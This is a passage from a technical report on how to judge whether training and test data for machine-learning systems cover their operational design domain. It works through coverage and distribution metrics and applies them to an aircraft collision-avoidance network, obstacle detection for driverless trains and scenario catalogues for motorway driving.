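The data fell far short of this. They occupied 6,455 of 192,000 cells (3.36 per cent) before the two physical rules were applied, and 2,001 of 76,416 (2.62 per cent) afterwards. Coverage fell because the rules removed a larger share of the occupied cells than of the empty ones. Counting rows would not have revealed the problem, because there were enough to average about 300 per occupied cell if every row had fallen inside the ODD.

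The more useful result is a list of the 74,415 empty cells, which engineers can turn into new scenarios. An entry might describe another aircraft 600 to 630 feet above one's own, which is climbing at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per minute, with 20 to 21 seconds until their closest approach. An engineer can simulate that situation, add the data and run the count again. Each encounter passes through dozens of cells before the closest approach, so filling the gaps should take fewer simulations than the list has entries.

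Once the list is empty, every required condition has been tried at least once. This is much weaker evidence than the hundreds of images per cell in the invented drone example, which let the applicant estimate an error rate. Stefani and colleagues accept that covering a cell does not prove that the network behaves correctly there. They also note that weighting every cell equally can direct effort towards situations that hardly ever occur. Their method would let developers leave out very unlikely combinations, but only if the certification authority agrees.

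For a network this simple, testers could also return to the original 55 million cells. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) noted that some low-complexity systems can be tested across the whole ODD at high resolution. A tester could feed the network the midpoint of every cell without simulating a flight. At an assumed 100,000 inputs per second, this would take about nine minutes and cover every previous advice and every vertical speed of the other aircraft. The test would show what the network advises in each cell but not how the encounter then unfolds, and someone would still have to define the right advice.

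### Choosing what to compare the data with

Filling every cell does not put the data in the right proportions. The same team addressed proportions in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, which compares each parameter with a target distribution. Developers look for the target in a fixed order:

1. They use representative records of real operation if they have them.
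2. Otherwise they use a representative simulation.
3. If there is none, they assume a distribution that makes physical sense, such as a uniform one, in which every value is equally likely, or a normal one, the familiar bell curve.
4. If no such assumption is reasonable, they turn to expert knowledge or existing standards.
5. If that fails too, they mark the parameter as undefined and investigate further.

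They record the source and the reasons in each case. Experts come late in this order, although the first step already depends on them. Someone who knows air traffic has to judge whether a year of real radar records from one airport represents the routes the system will fly.

In their own demonstration, the researchers based their targets on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions instead of real records, because real records take time to obtain. The same team simulated the encounters, chose the targets and judged the result. That is acceptable for demonstrating a method, but if an approval were done this way, nobody would have independently checked any of the three steps.

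### Four measures and the camera example

The study first uses bin coverage, the share of a parameter's bins that contain at least one data point. The criterion is 100 per cent. Developers should compare proportions only after this check.

The invented camera supplier from the start of the report can illustrate the measures, with its four cells of weather and light as the bins. Three of the four cells contain images, so coverage is 75 per cent, which is enough for the data to fail. The other measures show how far the proportions in the data are from those in operation.

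The chi-squared test compares the number of data points in each bin with the number expected under the target. If $O_i$ is the number observed in bin $i$, $n$ the total and $p_i$ the target share, then

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - n p_i)^2}{n p_i}.$$

A $\chi^2$ of zero means a perfect match. With four cells and the usual 5 per cent significance level, the test rejects the data if $\chi^2$ exceeds 7.8. The supplier's 10,000 images score 6,610.

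Here rejection is clearly right, but the test becomes too strict as datasets grow. Suppose 51, 19.5, 19.5 and 10 per cent of another supplier's images fall in the four cells, against targets of 50, 20, 20 and 10. With 10,000 images, $\chi^2$ is 4.5 and the data pass. With 100,000 images in the same proportions, it is 45 and they fail. More data let the test detect smaller deviations, but they don't make this deviation any more important.

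Stefani and colleagues tried the chi-squared test on the time to closest approach in the vertical system. They chose this variable because its distribution was almost uniform, like its target, so a useful test should have accepted it. The test rejected it for every number of bins they tried, so they dropped the test as a criterion and adopted two measures that do not grow with the size of the dataset.

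The first is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If $P_i$ is the target share of bin $i$ and $Q_i$ its share of the data,

$$D = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

This is also zero for a perfect match. It rises steeply when a condition is common in the target but rare in the data, and becomes infinite if the condition is missing from the data. To avoid infinite values, the researchers set a floor, treating each empty bin as if it held one millionth of the data, and rescale the shares to add up to one.

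The second measure is Cramér's V, which in their version removes the number of data points from the chi-squared result:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}.$$

The table applies both to the camera data. The last two columns show what each cell adds to $D$ and to $V^2$.

| Cell | Share of operation | Share of images | Added to $D$ | Added to $V^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 50% | 90% | −0.29 | 0.32 |
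| Wet day | 20% | 9% | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Dry night | 20% | 1% | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Wet night | 10% | 0% (floor: one millionth) | 1.15 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | **1.62** | **0.66** |

$V$ is the square root of 0.66, or about 0.81. On the study's scales, a divergence of 0.5 or more is a failure, as is a $V$ of 0.4 or more, so the camera data fail on both measures.

The missing wet nights account for most of the divergence, and the size of their contribution depends on the floor. With a floor of one in a thousand, $D$ is about 0.93 instead of 1.62, even though the images are the same. With a floor of one in a billion, it is about 2.31. No floor gives a correct value, because the true share of wet nights in the data is zero. $V$ needs no floor and stays at 0.81.

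The camera data fail with any of these floors, but in a closer case the choice of floor can change the rating. Suppose a dataset lacks one condition that makes up 3 per cent of operation and has the others in the right proportions to each other. With the researchers' floor, $D$ is 0.28, which they rate "moderate". With a floor of one in a thousand, it is 0.07, which they rate "good". Developers can avoid the problem by following the study's rule and calculating the divergence only once every bin contains data.

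### Results for the simulated encounters

The study gives these results for the two systems. It uses 20 bins for the speed of the other aircraft and lists 100 for every other parameter.

| Parameter | Target | Bin coverage | $D$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vertical system** | | | | |
| Relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| Own vertical speed | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
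| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| **Horizontal system** | | | | |
| Distance to the other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) |
| Bearing of the other aircraft | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) |
| Speed of the other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444 (excellent) | 0.0202 (excellent) |
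| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

Four of the eight parameters have empty bins and so fail before any comparison of proportions. Relative altitude shows why the comparison is still useful. The data occupy almost 90 per cent of its bins, but most of the data lie within 500 feet of the aircraft's own altitude, whereas the target distribution spreads over 2,800 feet in each direction. A developer who checked only coverage would see a few gaps at the edges and miss this concentration.

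The two measures appear to disagree about relative altitude, which fails on $D$ but is "good" on $V$. Stefani and colleagues attribute this to empty bins, which inflate the divergence. But the published values of $V$ do not fit the published formula. For the time to closest approach in the vertical system, a $V$ of 0.0013 with 1.97 million rows implies a $\chi^2$ of about 3.3. With 100 bins, the test rejects a parameter only if $\chi^2$ exceeds about 123, yet it rejected this one.

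The calculation probably also divided $\chi^2$ by the number of bins minus one. When two distributions differ only slightly, $V$ should be close to $\sqrt{2D}$. For distance to the other aircraft, this gives about 0.22, ten times the published 0.0212. Dividing $\chi^2$ by 99 as well gives 0.022, and the same correction works for the horizontal system's time to closest approach. If it also applies to relative altitude, the study's formula would give a $V$ of about 1.67 instead of 0.1682, changing the rating from "good" to "fail". Relative heading fails either way. The bin coverage figures are a smaller puzzle, because coverage of exactly 100 bins would have to be a whole-number percentage.

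A related problem is that the two rating scales contradict each other under the stated formula. A divergence just under 0.05 is rated "excellent", yet for small differences it corresponds to a $V$ of about 0.32, which is rated "poor". An applicant could choose whichever scale gave the better rating, which is a good reason to follow EASA's advice and set the requirements for a technique first. Stefani and colleagues say they set the scales themselves, as engineering guidance drawn from the statistical literature, because EASA prescribes no thresholds. They want stricter limits for parameters that matter more to safety, and consider this necessary before anyone uses the criterion to support certification.

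### When the target is wrong

A poor score shows that the data and the target differ, but either could be wrong. The normal distribution for relative altitude was an assumption, and Stefani and colleagues concede that it is probably too broad, because realistic encounters concentrate near small differences in altitude. If they are right, the dataset is more representative than its score indicates, and a developer who added thousands of encounters at 1,500 feet would raise the score but make the data less like real operation.

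The target distribution for the aircraft's own vertical speed has a similar weakness. The researchers justified a normal distribution by citing how aircraft behave in ordinary flight, but the data come from encounters in which the aircraft obeys an instruction to climb or descend about 30 seconds before closest approach, so its vertical speeds cluster around the values the system commands. A specialist in collision avoidance would probably have asked whether ordinary flight was the right comparison.

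Passing the check can be just as uninformative as failing it. The target distribution for time to closest approach is uniform, because this time falls steadily and the simulator records at a fixed rate. Almost any set of complete encounters would therefore score well on this measure, even one that repeated a single encounter a thousand times.

Both measures indicate a large mismatch in relative heading, but the uniform target assumes that aircraft meet equally often at every angle. This may be untrue in much of the airspace where the system would fly, because traffic follows routes. A developer might still want the training data to include every angle equally often, but somebody has to decide that before choosing the target.

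Even the limits of the ODD differed between the two studies. The completeness study used relative altitudes up to 1,500 feet and times up to 60 seconds, while the proportions study used 2,800 feet and 40 seconds. The researchers say they wanted to demonstrate a process, not settle the numbers. But the same rows nearly span the wider altitude range and extend well beyond the narrower one, so an applicant would have to set the limits before either result could count as evidence.

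### Rows that are not independent

The chi-squared test assumes that each data point is drawn independently, and EASA also wants developers to sample data independently. Rows from the same encounter are not independent, just as successive camera frames from one drive are not. If each encounter supplied 1,000 rows (an invented figure), 1.97 million rows would come from 1,970 encounters. The test would then count a thousand times more independent draws than there were, which may be another reason it rejected a nearly uniform parameter.

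Switching to Cramér's V does not solve this. The number of rows no longer affects the score, but a score based on a few encounters is still uncertain, and the study gives no margin of error. Completeness has the same weakness, since all 300 rows in a cell may come from a single flight. Counting encounters instead of rows in each cell would be a simple improvement, as would picking one random moment from each encounter before comparing proportions.

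### Right proportions in the wrong combinations

Proportions are compared one parameter at a time, so the comparison can miss gaps in how parameters combine. Suppose the other aircraft is above in half of the encounters and below in the other half, and one's own aircraft climbs in half and descends in half. If the target proportions are also half and half, each parameter has full bin coverage, a divergence of zero and a $V$ of zero. But one's own aircraft might be descending whenever the other is above and climbing whenever the other is below. The dataset would then contain no converging aircraft, which are the cases a collision avoidance system exists to handle.

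The completeness check would find this gap, because it covers combinations of all the parameters. But a dataset would pass that check with one row in each converging cell, even if the other 99 per cent of the data showed aircraft moving apart. A dataset can therefore pass both checks with badly wrong proportions between combinations. Stefani and colleagues leave those proportions outside the scope of their method.

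A developer could apply the same formulas to whole cells, as in the camera example, but would then need a target share for each of 76,416 cells. Few experts could supply those shares directly. The developer could instead estimate them from operational records, if there were enough, or from a model of how the parameters depend on one another.

The two checks can also conflict. The researchers check representativeness first, because adding data to correct the proportions changes which combinations the dataset contains. But filling 74,415 empty cells afterwards changes the proportions again, so the developer has to repeat the first check. If a cell makes up one millionth of operation, a proportional dataset needs about three million independent data points for a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. Filling rare cells deliberately and reweighting the results may be more practical.

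### The earlier ForMuLA study

EASA had already tried statistical checks of this kind with Collins Aerospace in a project that reported in April 2023. The report, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, describes a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error has less immediate consequences than bad advice seconds before a collision. The project was mainly about formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving properties of a program, but it also used statistics to assess data quality.

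According to Stefani and colleagues, the ForMuLA team compared how long the aircraft spent in each phase of flight with the normal distributions that the ODD prescribed. It relied mainly on the chi-squared test, which data passed or failed at a fixed significance level. The team found that the test could reject data that looked like a good match on a graph, and that changing the significance level could change the result but needed separate justification. It also warned that the test becomes unreliable when the dataset is small or some bins have few expected data points.

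Those last difficulties are the reverse of those in the collision study, where the test failed because there were so many rows. Together, these problems make a fairly strong case against using a chi-squared result alone as an acceptance criterion. A measure of how large the deviation is would be more useful to a developer. The ForMuLA approach did have an advantage over the later study, because its targets were part of the ODD and so specified what the data should look like before anyone ran the comparison.

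ForMuLA's check for completeness was simpler. The team combined two categories, mission type and operating environment, and inspected a plot of how the data were distributed across them. Stefani and colleagues criticise this for lacking a numerical measure and a rule for how finely to divide the ODD. Their own method provides such a measure, but they still used expert knowledge to choose the bin widths, making the altitude bins slightly smaller than the height of an Airbus A320. They also used bins of equal width across each range, although they suspected that advice given in good time should have finer bins than advice given a fraction of a second before a collision.

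## Automatic train operation: modelling how often each condition occurs

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a technical report that Hans-Werner Wiesbrock of the Berlin firm ITPower Solutions published in September 2026, describes one way to get a target share for every cell. People specify the frequency of each condition and how the conditions depend on one another. A program then calculates how often each combination should occur.

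Wiesbrock's example is an obstacle detector for a driverless train. Signalling equipment keeps trains apart, but a train with no staff on board must recognise other hazards itself. Wild, Becker and colleagues, in *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain*, describe this as a remaining challenge for automation. Developers can test such a train in different scenarios, varying the weather or the position of an obstacle. But according to Neumaier, Eiselein and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Data-Factory toolchain and perform ML/AI model training*, how to sample tests across and within scenarios "appears unsolved". Their team, at the German railway Deutsche Bahn, expects developers to settle the question with the authorities. Wiesbrock's method is one possible way to sample the tests.

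### Listing what a train can meet

The method starts with an ontology, a structured description of the things in an operational design domain, their properties and the relations between them. For a train, the things include the track, signals, road crossings, weather and other vehicles. Each property has a few classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong for wind. A cell is a combination of one class for every property.

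Herd and colleagues assumed that the probability of failure is roughly constant within each cell. Wiesbrock turns this into a rule that developers should keep dividing the properties more finely until the assumption holds. Wiesbrock concedes that developers can hardly achieve this systematically, and recommends making the model as fine as possible. The report's own speed class "fast" shows the difficulty, because it runs from 50 to 150 km/h. If this is the speed of the train, the braking distance at 150 km/h is about nine times that at 50 km/h, so the camera must detect a person from much further away.

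Object classes can also be too coarse. Neumaier and colleagues trained a detector further on images from Hamburg that included trains. It scored only 2.7 out of 100 for average precision on trains in a newer dataset, because they looked very different from the Hamburg trains. A model with a single "train" class would put both kinds in the same cell.

Developers can take part of the list from existing work. *Safe.trAIn*, an account by the German standards body DIN of a research project on driverless regional trains, lists a specification from May 2025 that classifies the operating conditions of fully automated rail vehicles. For roads, the standards organisation ASAM intends its OpenODD format to let users quantify how often certain conditions occur. In *Probabilistically Extended Ontologies a basis for systematic testing of ML-based systems*, Wiesbrock and Grossmann point out that a list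 without frequencies can help to check completeness but cannot show representativeness. They therefore attach a probability to every cell, which produces a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON).

### From single frequencies to combinations

The modeller first enters the frequency of each condition, ignoring all dependencies between conditions. For example, weather records can give the share of hours with snow, and another table can give the share of hours with low temperatures, but neither shows how often the two occur together.

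Suppose, with invented figures, that it is cold 20 per cent of the time and snows 5 per cent of the time. If snow and temperature were unrelated, it would snow in cold weather 1 per cent of the time and in milder weather 4 per cent of the time. The modeller adds the rule that snow falls only in the cold. It is then cold with snow 5 per cent of the time, cold without snow 15 per cent, and mild without snow 80 per cent. The overall frequencies of cold and snow are unchanged.

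The rule and the frequencies can also contradict each other. If someone entered 25 per cent for snow, at least 5 per cent of cases would have to combine snow with mild weather. The algorithm would return the closest possible compromise instead of failing. A developer should treat such a result as a sign that one of the inputs is wrong.

Most dependencies are looser than this. In the track example, Wiesbrock orders four types of line (urban, regional, freight, high-speed) and assumes that lines later in the order tend to have longer sections and gentler curves. Urban lines make up 10 per cent of cases and freight lines 40 per cent. The remaining figures are invented to continue the example. Regional lines make up 30 per cent of cases and high-speed lines 20 per cent, while 20 per cent of track sections curve sharply, 50 per cent gently and 30 per cent hardly at all.

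These seven frequencies do not determine how often each of the twelve combinations of line and curve occurs. With four types of line and three kinds of curve, $(4-1)\times(3-1)=6$ numbers remain free. The algorithm sets them by matching the two ordered lists from one end. All the urban lines get sharp curves, which uses up half of the sharp curves. Regional lines get the other half and then some of the gentle curves, and the matching continues down both lists. Wiesbrock compares this to bakeries along a street, each of which supplies the nearest shops that still need bread.

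This gives the tightest possible link, which is rarely realistic. The modeller can therefore add what the report calls noise. The program weights each combination by

$$e^{-\beta (i-j)^2},$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the positions of the line type and the curve type in their lists. It then rescales the rows and columns of the table repeatedly until the original frequencies hold again. A large $\beta$ keeps the link tight, and a $\beta$ of zero removes it. The table shows the resulting shares for five of the twelve combinations.

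| Combination | Tightest link | Some noise ($\beta = 1$) | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban line, sharp curve | 10% | 8.0% | 2% |
| Freight line, sharp curve | 0% | 1.9% | 8% |
| High-speed line, sharp curve | 0% | 0.04% | 4% |
| High-speed line, gentle curve | 0% | 4.2% | 10% |
| High-speed line, almost straight | 20% | 15.8% | 6% |

All three versions have the same frequencies for line types and for curves, so checking one parameter at a time would not distinguish them. Yet the share of cases that combine a freight line with sharp curves ranges from zero to 8 per cent. A railway engineer who knows the tight curves in freight yards would probably reject the first version, and one who knows high-speed lines would reject the last. With this method, experts don't have to write out every combination, but someone still has to choose the order of the classes and the amount of noise. Wiesbrock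 suggests setting the noise from measured correlations where data exist.

### Drawing test cases

Once the program has the joint distribution, it can draw random cases from it. To create a track, it picks a type of line and a number of sections, from three to seven. It then picks a class of length, curvature and direction for each section, such as "short, sharply curved, left". It replaces each class with an exact value from its range, joins the sections into a continuous track, and adds signals, a station, a wood and roads with moving cars.

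Such drawings help people find mistakes in the model. In the track example, the length and curvature of a section both depend on the type of line, but Wiesbrock describes no direct link between them. The program might therefore combine a 300-metre radius with a length of 2 kilometres, which would take the train round more than a full circle. This would be obvious in a drawing but could easily be missed in a table of frequencies. For this reason, Wiesbrock recommends reviewing simulated scenes with the future users.

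To test a camera system, developers must turn each case into an image. *KI-LOK*, a German research project on testing AI for railways, built software to do this. *Test and training data generation for object recognition in the railway domain* (2023) describes how the software samples tracks, houses, vehicles and signals, models them in three dimensions and produces labelled images. Testing real trains instead is highly complex, expensive and time-consuming, according to *A testing strategy to limit field tests* by Spenneberg, Bauer and colleagues. The simulated images still need to be compared with real ones, as the runway studies recommended.

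There is some evidence that using realistic frequencies changes the test result. For *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) trained a network to classify attributes of pedestrians in photographs. The developer's accuracy figure was about 95.5 per cent, but the researchers measured a clearly different accuracy when they selected test images evenly across combinations of attributes. Selecting images by the frequency of each single attribute brought the result much closer to the developer's figure, and including dependencies between attributes brought it closer still. The results were similar whether the researchers counted the single frequencies in the dataset or estimated them from public statistics and their own experience.

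This supports using rough estimates when nothing better is available. But the researchers drew all the test images from the training dataset and used the developer's figure as the standard. They showed that a model of frequencies can reproduce the proportions of a dataset, which is useful only if the dataset resembles real streets. Grube, Massah and colleagues also found that the composition of the test data strongly affects the measured result (*On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems*, 2024). Wiesbrock and Großmann were also on that team, so this is not independent confirmation.

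### How many cases a test needs

Random cases from the model also allow a tester to calculate when to stop. Let $p_0$ be the highest failure rate the customer accepts and $p$ the lower rate the developer expects. The required number of cases is

$$n \ge \left(\frac{z_\alpha s + z_\beta s_0}{p_0 - p}\right)^2.$$

Here $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and $s_0 = \sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$ are the standard deviations of a single pass-or-fail result at the two rates. The symbol $\alpha$ stands for the risk of rejecting a system that really has the expected rate, which Wiesbrock calls a type 1 error, and $\beta$ stands for the risk of accepting a system that is really at the limit, the type 2 error. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one that controls noise. The $z$ values come from the normal distribution and grow as the permitted risk shrinks.

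Suppose the customer accepts one failure in 1,000 cases and the developer expects one in 2,000, with risks of 5 per cent for $\alpha$ and 20 per cent for $\beta$. The $z$ values are then 1.645 and 0.842, and

$$n \ge \frac{\left(1.645\sqrt{0.0005 \times 0.9995} + 0.842\sqrt{0.001 \times 0.999}\right)^2}{0.0005^2} \approx 16{,}000.$$

In 16,000 cases, a system as good as the developer expects would fail about 8 times, and one at the limit would fail about 16 times. The tester would accept up to 12 failures.

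These settings favour the developer, because a good system has about a one-in-twenty chance of being rejected, while a system at the limit has about a one-in-five chance of passing. A customer concerned about safety would want these risks reversed, which requires about 20,000 cases. Limiting both risks to 5 per cent requires about 31,500. Many safety tests start by assuming that the system is unsafe, which swaps the definitions of the two types of error. A contract that specifies only "a type 1 error of 5 per cent" could therefore protect either party.

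The rule for the drone camera would require only 2,995 cases for the same limit of one in 1,000, but it allows no failures. A system with a true failure rate of one in 2,000, half the limit, would pass that test only about 22 per cent of the time. The additional cases allow a good system to be accepted even if it sometimes fails.

Real rail data are scarce even for a test of this size. *RailGoerl24* (2025), a public dataset for detecting people from a train, has 12,205 frames from a test centre in Görlitz. According to Neumaier and colleagues, these come from 61 scenes, so there are far fewer independent cases than frames. Bicycles appear in only two of its video sequences, once standing on the track and once lying on it. When the Deutsche Bahn team tested its detectors on newer data, the test set contained only two bicycles.

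Safety targets for trains may be much stricter than one failure in 1,000. Wiesbrock uses the example of a system that misses at most one person in a million. If the developer expects the system to miss people at half that rate, the same formula gives about 16 million test cases, each with a person on the track. That is about 1,300 times the number of frames in *RailGoerl24*, so nobody could run such a test on real images.

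In simulation, 100 computers each running one case per second would finish in about two days. But a flaw in the simulator that made only a few people per million easier to detect could change the verdict, and testers don't have enough real images to find a flaw that small. Developers may instead combine sensors. If a camera and a laser scanner each missed one person in 1,000, and their misses were independent, together they would miss one person in a million. Fog could impair both, however, so developers would need evidence that the misses are independent.

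Random sampling also produces few examples of rare conditions. If a person is on the track in one scene out of 10,000, a test of 16,000 scenes will contain only one or two such cases. To test a requirement about people, the tester therefore has to sample only from the part of the model in which a person is present. Wiesbrock uses the same technique to check that a system works equally well for everyone. In an invented example, a detector misses two dark-skinned people in 100 million and one light-skinned person in 10 billion. If the two groups are equally common, it misses about one person in 100 million on average, so it meets the requirement overall but fails it for dark-skinned people. Testing each group separately reveals the problem but requires a full-sized test for each.

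### Reweighting results that already exist

Companies often have test results from before anyone modelled the operating conditions. Wiesbrock shows how to convert them by assigning each test case to a cell and weighting it by the cell's share of operation divided by the cell's share of the test data.

For the invented camera supplier, each dry-day image gets a weight of $50/90$, or about 0.56, each wet-day image $20/9$, or 2.2, and each dry-night image $20/1$, or 20. The three tested cells then contribute

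$$0.5 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2.9$$

percentage points to the overall error rate. Wet nights, a tenth of operation, remain untested. The camera might handle all of them correctly or none, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 2.9 to 12.9 per cent. No weight can narrow that range, because there are no results to multiply.

Even the 2.9 points are much less certain than an estimate from 10,000 images would normally be. After reweighting, the 100 dry-night images carry a fifth of the total weight and account for about 97 per cent of the sampling variance. The estimate is only about as precise as one from 760 images sampled in operational proportions. Wiesbrock notes that reweighting changes the statistical significance of the results, and a report that gave the new error rate beside the old sample size would mislead its readers.

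The conversion works only if every cell that occurs in operation contains test results. The main text of *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* states this condition for the opposite calculation, in which a tester predicts the results of a given test set. For converting existing results to operation, it requires only that the model be complete. The camera model is complete because it includes all four cells, but the conversion still fails for wet nights. The mathematical appendix starts with the safer assumption that the same cells are empty in both distributions.

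Neumaier and colleagues had to leave images from the French railway company SNCF out of their evaluation because SNCF had labelled them under a different scheme. Someone would have to translate the labels into a common set of cells before such images could be weighted.

Collecting new images is better than stretching 100 old ones. Wiesbrock and Großmann propose dividing the tests between cells by Neyman allocation, a standard method that gives more tests to cells that are common in operation or have uncertain results. If $w_c$ is a cell's share of operation and $e_c$ its error rate, its share of the tests should be proportional to

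$$w_c\sqrt{e_c(1-e_c)}.$$

With the example's assumed error rates, a customer ordering 10,000 new test images would ask for about 2,700 dry days, 1,500 wet days, 3,300 dry nights and 2,500 wet nights. The standard error of the overall rate would be 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.22 if the images matched the proportions found in operation. Wiesbrock and Großmann's printed formula omits the square root, and a test planned with it would be no more precise than one using the operational proportions.

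### Comparing training data with the model

Developers can also use the model as a target distribution for training data. Wiesbrock suggests taking a random sample of the data, labelling it as finely as the model requires and comparing its distribution with the model's using a standard statistical test. This test could be one of the measures from the collision avoidance study. Detailed labelling is slow, so developers may first merge classes, for example by treating light, medium and dark green as one colour.

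Merging classes can hide gaps, as the drone's single low-light category did. If the camera's customer merged wet and dry conditions, the comparison would not show that wet nights are missing. Someone who knows the hazards should therefore decide which classes developers may merge.

The model, like the specification that left out trams, cannot be used to find its own omissions. Using the same model for both training and test data makes this worse. If nobody entered maintenance workers in the ontology, a training set without them would pass the comparison, and the random test cases would not contain them either.

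### Who supplies the frequencies

Wiesbrock proposes that the model also serve as a requirements document, recording which objects the customer expects, what properties they have and how often they occur together. The customer can then attach a measurable requirement, such as a maximum failure rate, and the developer must demonstrate that the system meets it under those conditions. Neither the draft medicines annex nor EASA's example of counting data in each cell requires anyone to write down how often each combination occurs.

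This makes disagreements easier to find. A railway operator can look at the diagram and object that its trains rarely run on high-speed lines, and an auditor can ask where a frequency came from. Wiesbrock says people without technical training can read the diagram, which is plausible for the list of objects. The noise settings are harder to judge, and an operator would probably need simulated scenes or a table like the one for curves.

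The customer is not necessarily the right person to supply the numbers. An operator knows its routes and timetable but may have no records of how often people walk on the track. National statistics are more systematic but may not match conditions on a particular line. Wiesbrock suggests estimating how often each type of weather occurs from annual averages for Germany, and each time of day from its length. But a regional line that closes at midnight has far fewer journeys in the dark than the length of the night would imply, and a mountain line gets more snow than the national average. A railway engineer would weight each part of the day by the number of trains that run in it.

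Where no statistics exist, modellers make assumptions. According to the summary of *KI-LOK*, the probabilities come from statistical data or common sense, followed by an empirical check. That check matters most for rare and dangerous events, which have the fewest data.

If a model misstates how often a condition occurs, testing can give a precise but wrong failure rate. Suppose a detector misses one obstacle in 5,000 by day and one in 200 at night, and the overall limit is one in 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. In the customer's model, 10 per cent of operation is at night, so the expected failure rate is 0.068 per cent and the detector should pass. If the true share is 30 per cent, the failure rate is 0.164 per cent and it should fail. Drawing 160,000 cases from the wrong model would typically give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.055 to 0.081 per cent, and drawing more would only narrow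 the interval around the wrong figure.

The tester could report results for day and night separately, which would show the weakness at night however much of the operation takes place then. The customer could also repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest shares of night operation that a railway engineer considers plausible. If the verdict changes within that range, as it does in this example once night exceeds about 17 per cent of operation, the customer needs better records before approving the system.

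### What the railway example demonstrates

Wiesbrock demonstrates how to build such a model but does not show that a train system is safe. Many of the frequencies are illustrative, and the track example assumes that a railway institute would supply the data. The simulated scene has one train, two roads with a car on each, a few signals, a station and a wood, but no pedestrians, although people on the track are the report's main example of a hazard. The cars do not slow down as they approach the railway, and a driver or a crossing engineer would want to correct this before anyone counted near-collisions.

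*KI-LOK* tried an early version of the method on an object detector, as a proof of concept with selected scenarios. According to its summary, no known method when the project began would have allowed approval of safety-critical AI components under EN 50128, a European standard for railway software. Wiesbrock next plans to examine the new technique in depth on a concrete AI system and then compare it with conventional methods.

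## Road driving: comparing recordings with a catalogue of scenarios

Wiesbrock's railway model gives a frequency for each combination of conditions, but danger on a road often depends on how a situation develops. A count of images from wet nights does not show whether the car in the next lane stayed in its lane or pulled in front. Automated driving researchers therefore divide recordings into scenarios and compare them with a catalogue of scenario categories. One category is the cut-in, in which another vehicle changes lane and becomes the vehicle directly ahead.

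*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, defines two kinds of coverage. The first is how much of the operational design domain (ODD) the recorded scenarios reach. If part of the ODD is missing, developers need more recordings. The second is how much of the recorded driving the catalogue describes. Developers may need a larger catalogue if some of that driving fits no category.

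### Two kinds of coverage

To measure coverage of the ODD, de Gelder and colleagues describe its conditions with tags, such as "rain" or "truck", and attach every tag that applies to each recorded scenario. Let $L$ be the set of tags, $C$ the set of categories, $N(l,c)$ the number of scenarios in category $c$ with tag $l$, and $n$ the number that the developer wants for each pairing of a tag and a category. The coverage is then

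$$\frac{1}{n\,|L|\,|C|}\sum_{l \in L}\sum_{c \in C}\min\big(n,\ N(l,c)\big).$$

The minimum prevents a surplus in one pairing from making up for a shortage in another. With $n=1$, the result is the share of pairings that occur at least once.

For coverage of the recorded driving, the simplest measure counts moments. If $T$ is the set of recorded moments and $M(t)$ the number of catalogued scenarios under way at moment $t$, the coverage is

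$$\frac{1}{n\,|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\min\big(n,\ M(t)\big).$$

With $n=1$, this is the share of time covered by at least one category. De Gelder and colleagues also use a measure that counts vehicles instead of moments, because a catalogue can cover the car ahead but not the one alongside.

Either kind of coverage can be high while the other is low. In this invented example, the catalogue has two categories (car-following and cut-in) and four tags (dry, wet, day and night), which gives eight pairings. Each recording lasts 100 hours, and $n$ is 1.

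| | City recording | Motorway recording |
|---|---|---|
| What the car met | Both categories with all four tags, but mostly trams, cyclists and parked vans that no category describes | Only dry days, nearly always behind another car, and no cut-ins |
| Pairings that occur | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Coverage of the ODD | 100% | 25% |
| Time in a catalogued scenario | 10 hours | 95 hours |
| Coverage of the recorded driving | 10% | 95% |

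A developer who calculated only how much of the ODD the recording covers would accept the city recording without learning that the catalogue omits trams. The motorway recording contains no rain or darkness, but a developer would still accept it after calculating only how much of the recorded driving the catalogue covers.

The measure also checks one tag at a time, so the city recording could score 100 per cent without any wet nights.

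### Results from German motorways

De Gelder and colleagues tested the measures on HighD, a dataset of more than 40,000 kilometres of driving that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as if it were the one making the recording, and assumed it could see other vehicles up to 100 metres away. This gave 109,986 short recordings, in which a program found more than 200,000 scenarios from ten categories.

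Eighteen tags described the surrounding vehicles' type, position, relative speed, acceleration and lane changes. Every tag occurred at least ten times in every category, so coverage of the ODD was 100 per cent when ten occurrences were required ($n=10$). For $n=100$, coverage calculated from the published counts is 96.6 per cent. Much of the shortfall comes from rare combinations of lane changes. For example, the recording vehicle changed lane ahead of another vehicle while a nearby vehicle moved to the right in only 12 scenarios.

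None of the 18 tags described the weather, the light or the road, so a dataset with no wet roads could have scored just as well. De Gelder and colleagues recommend deriving the tags from the ODD description, using an international standard that lists suitable tags.

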